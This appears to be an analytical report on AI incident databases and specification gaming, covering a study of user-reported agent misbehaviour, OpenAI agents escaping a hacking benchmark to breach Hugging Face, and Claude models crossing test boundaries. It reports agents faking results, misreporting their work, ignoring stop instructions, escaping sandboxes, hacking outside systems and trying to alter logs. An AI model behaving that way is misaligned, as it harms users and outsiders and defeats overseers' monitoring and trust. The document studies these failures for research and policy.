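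Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A claim with no evidence scores 2, and a screenshot that could easily show an ordinary mistake scores 3. A 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with innocent explanations less plausible, but the evidence can be partial or the behaviour minor. Evidence that scores 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous evidence of something serious, strategic and covert. The prompt required the model to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when unsure.

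Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the researchers reduced these to 698 incidents by removing duplicates. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182 incidents, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a 5.

To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

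κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to (i − j)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater used each score. Squaring the difference makes a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus.

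This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. A consensus of two people is less noisy than either person alone, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked Claude Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on these same 52 posts, which probably inflates its measured agreement a little.

A bigger worry is that the 52 posts deliberately mixed relevant and irrelevant cases, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. When real cases are this rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly passed one unsuitable post in every thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would give a better estimate of how many are genuine.

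### Removing the duplicates

One event can produce many posts. The most popular, in which an agent bulk-deleted a researcher's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895.

Software first grouped posts with similar wording, which produced 809 groups. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped at least slightly, leaving 690. A final review covered every group of three or more posts. The researchers describe this review as manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

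The review separated six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data. The software had combined them into one group because each was close enough in time and wording to another in the group. The review also merged two groups that described the same event.

It also seems to have introduced errors. It counted five posts about Replit, a coding platform with an AI agent, as five incidents. But two describe the deletion of what appears to be the same production database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' agents. Two incidents would be a more natural count. The database deletion also appears to be one the press covered in July 2025, before the collection period began, so the dates show when people posted, which isn't always when the incident happened.

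Three extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698. But the AIID's editors struggle to decide what counts as one incident even with full news articles, and a screenshot usually contains less information.

### Is the number rising?

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose about 1.3-fold. Growing discussion of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase in incidents.

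The increase could mean that agents became more likely to misbehave, but there are other explanations. Several new agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source system that people can connect to their email and other accounts. More people using agents would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as well as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also accept that users may have become more likely to post good evidence. The story of the deleted emails went viral in the final month, which may have encouraged others to share similar ones.

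The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's count, and more than 1,600 for the year by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

July's count of more than 300 incidents is close to the 319 that the researchers counted in the original study for the 32 days to 12 March. They had estimated growth of about 47 percent a month, and at that rate July would have brought roughly 1,900 incidents. Unless the Observatory has changed its methods, the early growth didn't last.

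### How much of this had the AIID recorded?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the AIID captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, but they don't give a number.

The AIID's totals allow a rough guess. It added 217 incident IDs of every kind between November 2025 and April 2026, a period that mostly overlaps with the study. Even if all 217 had been on the researchers' list of 698, they would have covered less than a third of it. In the next batch, Atherton placed 11 of 148 IDs in the agentic and cybersecurity group. At the same rate, about 16 of the 217 would belong to that group, which is roughly 2 percent of 698. The true figure could easily be half or double that, since some of the 16 would be hacks by people and other groups may contain matches.

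At least one case, the email deletion, did reach the AIID, in the batch from May to July, a few months after the posts about it. It had ten times as many posts as any other incident in the study, and its victim worked on AI at Meta, so it was much more newsworthy than most.

The rest don't necessarily belong in the AIID, because its editors require harm or a near miss and many of the study's incidents involved neither. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a file to disk although the user had put Codex in read-only mode. The incident is relevant to research on whether agents respect restrictions, but it isn't clear that it harmed anyone. The gap therefore comes partly from the AIID's admission rule and partly from cases its editors never saw, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

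### Which cases resemble specification gaming?

Scheming and specification gaming overlap, but neither includes all of the other. The boat in CoastRunners gamed its score openly. An agent that secretly ignores an instruction may be scheming, but it hasn't satisfied the instruction even literally. The study has no separate category for gaming, although its scoring prompt includes "sabotaging or manipulating tests in order to pass them" among the behaviours of interest.

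| What the user reported | Resembles gaming? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent repeatedly said it had fixed a dashboard, then made up data so that the fix seemed to work | Yes | The dashboard looked right but the bug remained |
| An AI system presented profits and win rates from tests of a trading strategy that it had never run | Yes | The answer had the form of a test report without the test |
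| An agent creating a demo account gave it a paid subscription by editing the production database | Probably | It finished the task in a way the user hadn't approved |
| An agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop | No | It broke the instruction outright |
| An agent attacked a software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code | No | The attack didn't satisfy the objective of getting the code accepted |
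| A coding tool told to clear a cache deleted a whole drive | No | It probably misunderstood the instruction |

The fake dashboard closely resembles the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object. The attack on a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib was the most alarming case in the collection and the study's only incident to score 8, but it is a poor example of gaming.

The researchers don't say how many incidents belong to each category, but they report that deceptions "most often" involved fake activities, which suggests that cases like the dashboard are fairly common in the collection. Some of these will be plain errors. In one reported case, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored the posts, said it had saved files when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. A model that had lost track of what it had done might say the same thing.

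In one later case, gaming affected a stranger. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose OpenClaw agent got its user a place in a popular morning class by removing somebody else from the waiting list. If the user simply asked for a place, the agent met the request in a way the user presumably didn't want. The harm was small, but the one clear case of gaming that appears in both the gaming list and the AIID didn't harm an outsider.

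Users' posts can capture cases like these because the person posting often wrote the instructions. Unlike a journalist covering a product, someone who asked an agent to fix a bug knows the objective, at least in the everyday sense, and can see that the bug is still there. However, the user can't see the reward the developer used in training, so posts on X can reveal specification gaming but can rarely show that it was reward hacking.

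### What a screenshot leaves out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. X attracts technology professionals, so the collection probably contains too many coding agents and too few uses in healthcare, education or government. Most of the Observatory's 2026 cases also came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye. Developers who work under confidentiality rules may be unable to post, and less technical users may not realise that anything odd has happened. The study is therefore biased towards what programmers notice and want to share, rather than towards newsworthy harm.

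It also has no denominator, so the 698 incidents can't show how often agents misbehave or whether one company's agents are worse than another's.

The researchers say that perhaps the most fundamental problem is distinguishing misbehaviour from incompetence. They note that the more severe harms are hard to attribute to scheming. In one case, Claude Code deleted a production system containing two and a half years of student submissions. In another, an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund transferred about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny amount. An agent that doesn't understand the consequences of a command could do either.

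Many of the posts also rely on what the model said when its user confronted it. The agent with the fake dashboard said it had made up the data "so you'd stop being angry", and the one with the imaginary trading tests said it wanted to sound authoritative. These stated motives are weaker evidence than what the agents did, because a model that tends to agree with its users may also agree with an accusation, and it may have no reliable access to why it did something. The researchers advise caution about written reasoning for a similar reason.

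*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares scheming research to early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into animals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason to look outside the laboratory. Their method helps with the problem of artificial experiments, but each screenshot is still an anecdote, and collecting 698 of them doesn't remove the temptation to see human motives. The best cases are useful for showing that the behaviour can occur, but as a measure of how common it is, the collection has most of the problems of a gaming list.

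### Hundreds of events in one OECD entry

The study made the news in late March 2026, and the OECD monitor recorded it in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. The entry classifies the whole study as one AI incident, so a count of the monitor's entries would give nearly 700 reported events the same weight as the false citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing.

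The entry lists 15 articles, seven of them from Greek news sites. The classifying model labelled 14 as describing an incident and one, from The Cool Down, as describing a hazard because it reported no direct harm. All 15 articles concern the same research, so the different labels must come from how journalists wrote it up or how the model classified the articles. According to the machine-written explanation, the case also meets the criteria for harm to critical infrastructure, but the researchers discuss critical national infrastructure mainly as something that future agents could damage.

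The Observatory's July figures appear as another single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which covers more than 300 reported incidents. The monitor also groups separate events at different companies into one entry. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), from August, combines escapes from testing environments by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

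This happens because the monitor is built around news events, and when a newspaper reports on a study, the event is the study's publication. The monitor may count some long-running stories more than once, but its total is clearly far too low for the cases in this study.

### Confidential reports and subpoenas

Company staff see much more than journalists or X users do, and aviation offers a model for getting them to report it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

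Near-miss reporting would suit specification gaming well, because people can report a near miss even when nobody was harmed and no journalist covered it. An engineer who discovered that a reward favoured faked results could describe the reward, the exploit and the repair, which annotators of news stories have to guess. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their monitoring to near-miss reporting in aviation and to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A cluster of Yellow Card reports is a reason to investigate, even though individual reports can be wrong.

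The aviation model would need some changes. It mainly protects individuals from their regulator, but McGregor's experience with the AIID suggests that AI companies worry more about private lawsuits. Removing names may not help much if only one company has a product that fits the description. Voluntary reports alone also wouldn't supply a denominator, although AI companies could calculate one from their own logs.

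Those logs may be quite good at revealing misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an independent AI evaluator, scores agents on how far they knowingly overstepped their task and how much they did to hide it. It includes 25 incidents in which the agent did both, and in five of those it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its transcripts or other logs in any of these incidents. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. A company that did this monitoring would have both the incidents and a count of the tasks in which they could have happened.

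Investigators can also demand records. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most a third of them.

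That is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, and the incidents come from tests, not products. They are not necessarily gaming, though the complaint accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks", according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out. The company had introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment in September and disclosed six more incidents with it, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Voluntary disclosure produces some cases, but the company still chooses which ones to disclose.

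### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report could remove some of that choice, but the main ones focus on serious harm. A chatbot that fakes a bug fix would rarely qualify under the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

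Who has to report also depends on the kind of system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act originally set an August 2026 start for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. A company that makes only high-risk products may therefore not have to report yet.

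Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Most kinds of incident in the law's definition involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

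Some gaming without a victim could meet that exception. For example, Boone reports that OpenAI found agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts. If such an agent suppressed alerts deceptively to get its work past a check, and the danger were great enough, OpenAI might have to report it. But the exception wouldn't cover the fake dashboard, because the agent deceived a customer and the risk was far from catastrophic.

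Gaming that harms an outsider can also fall outside disclosure rules. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the case voluntarily. California's disclosure rules did not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

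New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It will take effect on 1 January 2027.

Even a reported case may not reach a public database. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law, and developers confidentially submit their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents. That might give the public a count, but probably not enough detail for AIID editors to write an entry or for anyone else to recognise a gamed objective.

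## What happens when a test failure harms an outsider?

The search for matches between Krakovna's list and the AIID found no event that was both clearly gaming and clearly harmful. One has happened since, though in testing rather than in a product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

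The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and prove it by producing a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking tasks, and that it had left off the filters that block such work in its products. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more restricted form. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

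Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on an internal service, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it doesn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
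| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data and a private file from a user's account. They also used accounts at four other services without permission. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

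When Hugging Face made that announcement, it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in but not which model powered it. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, both of which imply a person with bad intentions. For five days, a careful annotator with only the public record would probably have labelled the event malicious use. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Without OpenAI's records, the AIID might still list the case as an unsolved hack.

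### A case that meets both admission rules

This case easily meets the AIID's requirements because it has a specific event, identifiable systems, good evidence and a harmed outsider. The presumption against test failures doesn't apply to one that escaped the test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives the date as 11 July and lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, but omits the owners of the other accounts. OpenAI belongs on the list because the agents crashed one of its services.

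The case would also meet Krakovna's criterion for a clear hack. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit the flaw it is given, but OpenAI found that its agents looked for the solutions elsewhere, which it calls reward hacking.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, gives a different account of the agents' goal. The agents could already produce a flag for any task without solving it properly, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An automated scorer might still detect this, so the agents spent nearly all their effort making their answers look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

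Both accounts describe gaming. In METR's, the agents were trying to fool a judge, which makes it closer to the case of the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object. METR draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts that include written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. But the agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, which is stronger evidence than a stated motive. OpenAI found such attempts too, but says none of those it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

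It is unclear whether any gaming list has added the case. The two copies of Krakovna's spreadsheet compared earlier are too old to contain it, but the current version or the online repository of Dharna and colleagues might.

### If nobody outside had been hurt

Events in the weeks before the break-in suggest what would have been recorded if the failure had stayed inside the test. By early July, agents had got past their network restrictions, taken control of an internal service and crashed it. OpenAI reported the underlying software flaw to the vendor on 6 July. The fuller public account of the agents' actions came in August, as part of the explanation of the Hugging Face break-in.

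The AIID mentions the early July activity only in its background notes to incident 1604. If nothing else had happened, the editors would probably have left it out or filed it as an issue. The OECD monitor might have recorded it if newspapers had found out about it. A gaming list could have included it even without a victim, but only if somebody at OpenAI had written it up. The harm to Hugging Face may therefore be the main reason outsiders know about the gaming.

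### Reward hacking, weak containment or following instructions

OpenAI's evidence for reward hacking comes from the models' training runs as well as the incident itself. When it reviewed those runs, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. However, OpenAI reconstructed this evidence after the fact, and it doesn't report an experiment in which it removed those rewards and the behaviour disappeared.

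Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. The unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the benchmark but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent that can't earn the score honestly must either cheat or stop, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent.

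None of this would have harmed Hugging Face if the test environment had contained the agents. OpenAI had warnings on 27 June and 5 July, and restarted the tests two days after the second. It says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach insists on separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and thinks that taking a large number of actions doesn't make an AI rogue. That seems right about the harm, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents were looking for a way out.

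A more sceptical reading is that the models did the aggressive hacking OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI says the evaluation prompts models to attempt advanced attacks by complex routes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that in both companies' cases the models kept working on their assigned tests and didn't pursue independent goals. OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't judge how far the instructions invited an attack on someone else's systems.

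The best evidence against this reading is a training task on 8 May, in which the same tendency appeared without the aggressive prompt. An agent had to complete an ordinary spreadsheet that referred to files it couldn't reach. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried to break through to the internet. It failed and harmed nobody.

The instructions and safeguards clearly matter, though. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software from one of its products, and the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. This makes the case weaker evidence about released products, but it is still a case of gaming, since a model that cheats only under some prompts is still cheating.

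Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, sees the case as the kind of misalignment that people had long predicted. It does resemble those predictions, particularly in how far the agents went for a trivial goal. The three explanations are also compatible. The reward explains what the agents were aiming for, the prompt and missing safeguards explain why they were willing to attack, and the weak containment explains why the attack reached an outsider. An incident database could accurately file the event under any of the three, but a search for reward hacking would find it only if it were filed under the reward explanation.

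### One incident ID and several monitor entries

The AIID files everything under one ID, which had 12 reports once the database had added a technical reconstruction from late September. Its notes cover events from early July onwards, and its entity list includes the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the short description, the models "accessed test solutions", with no mention of cheating or a reward.

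The OECD monitor has at least two entries on the event. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* says that the models were trying to cheat on a test. It also says that no customer data was stolen, which is hard to reconcile with the private file that OpenAI later reported from a user's account. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles may explain the discrepancy. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds the four other services. Its machine-written explanation names the system as ChatGPT, but OpenAI was testing research configurations, and the chatbot its customers use was not involved.

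The August entry that groups escapes at four companies may count the event a third time. By contrast, the monitor undercounts Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests between April and July, but OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats these as one event. Comparing the two companies by counting entries would therefore give the wrong number for both, because an entry does not always correspond to one event.

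### Anthropic's milder cases

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour by its Claude models. Anthropic groups the cases into four categories and considers their real-world impact minimal. It withholds the names of most organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check much of its account. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

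In the case that made the news, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, it was working through an exercise in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

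Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence and gaming overlap, but only some of the actions look like gaming:

| What Claude did | Gaming? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool | Probably | It seems to have found a loophole in the tool's rules |
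| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee | Possibly | It may have completed the task by a route that the designers hadn't intended |
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Unclear | It depends on what the task asked for |
| Submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped first | No | It went past the point where the task should have ended |
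| Sent the false murder tip | Doubtful | It carried out a very loose instruction, with a harmful side effect |

Whether a case counts as specification gaming often depends on whether the stated objective included the restriction. Suppose someone asks for a dataset and Claude gets it by dodging a fee. If the person said "use only free sources", Claude has disobeyed, but if the person never thought to say so, Claude has followed the request literally and missed its intent. Anthropic's descriptions are too brief to tell which happened.

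Even within a single company's report, the clearest gaming and the clearest risk to outsiders come from different cases. The false tip would probably qualify for the AIID as a near miss, because the website's spam filter, not Claude, kept it from the detectives. The link-shortening trick is the best candidate for a gaming list, but it probably wouldn't enter the AIID because it apparently harmed nobody.

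### How common are such crossings?

The OpenAI break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, as Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

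Most of these four incidents don't look like reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reading of the evidence was biased towards continuing, and that it had acted recklessly. Anthropic had every transcript and still revised its explanation within six weeks, so causes inferred from news stories seem even less reliable.

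Anthropic's numbers come with denominators, as do those from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The rates differ enormously:

| Search | Runs with a crossing | Total examined | Approximate rate |
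|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first scan | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, so Anthropic's first three incidents account for six runs and all four incidents account for seven. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and counted any action beyond the test's scope. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and most of the transcripts in its wider scan came from work that gave Claude little chance to break in. Each rate is correct, but the choice of denominator can make the same company's models look reckless or almost perfectly safe.

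OpenAI and Anthropic count the tests at AISI differently. OpenAI (2026) describes 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic counts nine runs of its own model. OpenAI also notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do with the internet, so some of the crossings may reflect vague instructions.

The two developers' disclosures show that such crossings can happen with several models and in tests run by different organisations, and they give a minimum number of cases. They can't give a general rate, because each company decides what to search for and what to publish, and California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI left many incidents out. A developer that has reported nothing may have safer models or may not have looked for incidents.

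Counting agents instead of incidents wouldn't solve this. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many joined after reading other agents' posts on the board, so the 700 are closer to one failure that spread than to 700 independent failures.

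## Do laboratory examples predict failures in deployed systems?

A laboratory example might help predict whether deployed systems can fail in the same way, how often they will, or how much harm those failures will do. Each prediction needs different evidence, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

One good example, even from a toy system, is enough to show that a failure can occur in deployed products if they share the conditions that produced it. The boat in CoastRunners circled for points because it could raise its score without finishing the race. A coding assistant could do something similar if it can pass its tests without writing working code.

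A rate needs a denominator, and the tasks behind it have to resemble ordinary use. An estimate of harm also has to take account of what the system can change, who relies on its work and whether anyone checks it. A made-up result is harmless in a sealed test environment but could be serious if a hospital acts on it. Roughly,

expected harm per task = P(opportunity) × P(gaming | opportunity) × average harm per case.

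An opportunity for specification gaming is a loophole that the system notices. Researchers often plant a loophole in every task and measure how often the system exploits it, so opportunities are far more common in these tests than in ordinary work. Suppose a model exploits half the loopholes it notices, but notices a loophole in only 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. It would game 50 percent of the tasks in a test where every task has an obvious loophole, but users would get a gamed result in only 1 of every 2,000 tasks.

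### A deleted answer file and an empty model

Krakovna's list has an entry, dated 2013, about GenProg, a research program that repairs bugs in other programs by evolutionary search. GenProg scores each version of the faulty code by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests compared each version's output with a file of correct answers. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes the resulting "fix", which deleted the answer file and output nothing.

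*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives a slightly different version, in which many perfect solutions suddenly appeared. One candidate had deleted the files for all of them, and the test then gave the others full marks. This version cites a 2010 paper, so the event probably happened earlier than the list's date suggests.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a recent case. The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small predictive model on it and report its accuracy. An automatic checker checked that the report contained accuracy figures and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted plausible invented figures with an empty file.

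| | GenProg | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the test | It gave full marks when the correct answers were missing | It checked that a model file existed but not what was in it |
| Search method | Random changes, with selection for passing tests | Reading the checker and reasoning about what it left out |
| Access | Candidate programs could delete the answer file | The agent could read the checker and write the files it looked for |
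| Knowledge of the designer's intent | None beyond the test results | Written instructions for the whole job |
| Consequences | Researchers found broken programs with perfect scores and changed the test | A second, hidden check caught the fake inside a sealed environment |

In both cases, a system could pass the test without producing the required output. Weimer advised test writers in his talk to ask whether an empty program could pass their tests. Asking the same question about the 2026 checker would have exposed its flaw. The old example was therefore a useful warning about a very different system 13 years later, because the tests shared a weakness even though the search methods differed.

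The differences limit what else the old example can predict. GenProg judged repairs only by test results, so it couldn't distinguish a real repair from a fake one with the same score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was instructed to train a model but submitted an empty file, which its written reasoning described as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". If a system can read instructions, developers can try to train it to follow their intent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited nothing in the same benchmark. But a system that can read the checker can also find a loophole in one attempt, whereas GenProg could find one only by random search. Examples from random search probably understate how quickly a current agent could find a loophole, and they can't be used to predict whether it would use one.

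The consequences depended mostly on what the programs could access. Some of GenProg's other programs could send email, though their score didn't depend on it. They sent so many emails to GenProg's developers, who were using Amazon's servers, that Amazon warned the developers about spam.

### From one anecdote to a failure rate

The deleted file is one anecdote, but researchers have also measured how often GenProg fails. It was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 defects in large programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked its patches and found correct ones for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the inputs in the original tests. Some of those tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could pass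 even if the program's output was wrong.

Of the 55 supposed repairs, 53 (96 percent) satisfied the acceptance tests without properly fixing the defect. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Some patches introduced new security vulnerabilities, which could have put users at risk if a company had installed them.

When Qi and colleagues gave GenProg better tests and reran the cases it had got wrong, it produced no patches. It may have had no way to fix most of these defects, in which case only a loophole could pass every test. The 96 percent therefore doesn't measure how strongly GenProg favoured loopholes over correct repairs. Difficulty seems to matter for language models too. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

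### The evidence on language models up to mid-2025

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* evaluates the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking. Three raters scored each study on three kinds of validity.

Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. The experiment in which reasoning models hacked a chess game may lack it, because the models might have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Content validity is whether the study covers the important forms of the behaviour, and this experiment tested only one setting. External validity is whether the result would hold elsewhere, particularly in real use.

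The review rated reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies. It scored the chess experiment "reasonable" for construct validity and "proceed with caution" on the other two criteria. In the second study, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of trials, and further training against gaming didn't eliminate it. The review scored this study "proceed with caution" on all three criteria. None of the 19 studies got the top score for external validity.

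The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models hack their rewards. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its main uncertainty is whether models would hack rewards under natural conditions. That they can do so is fairly well established, so the doubt is mostly about how often it happens in ordinary use.

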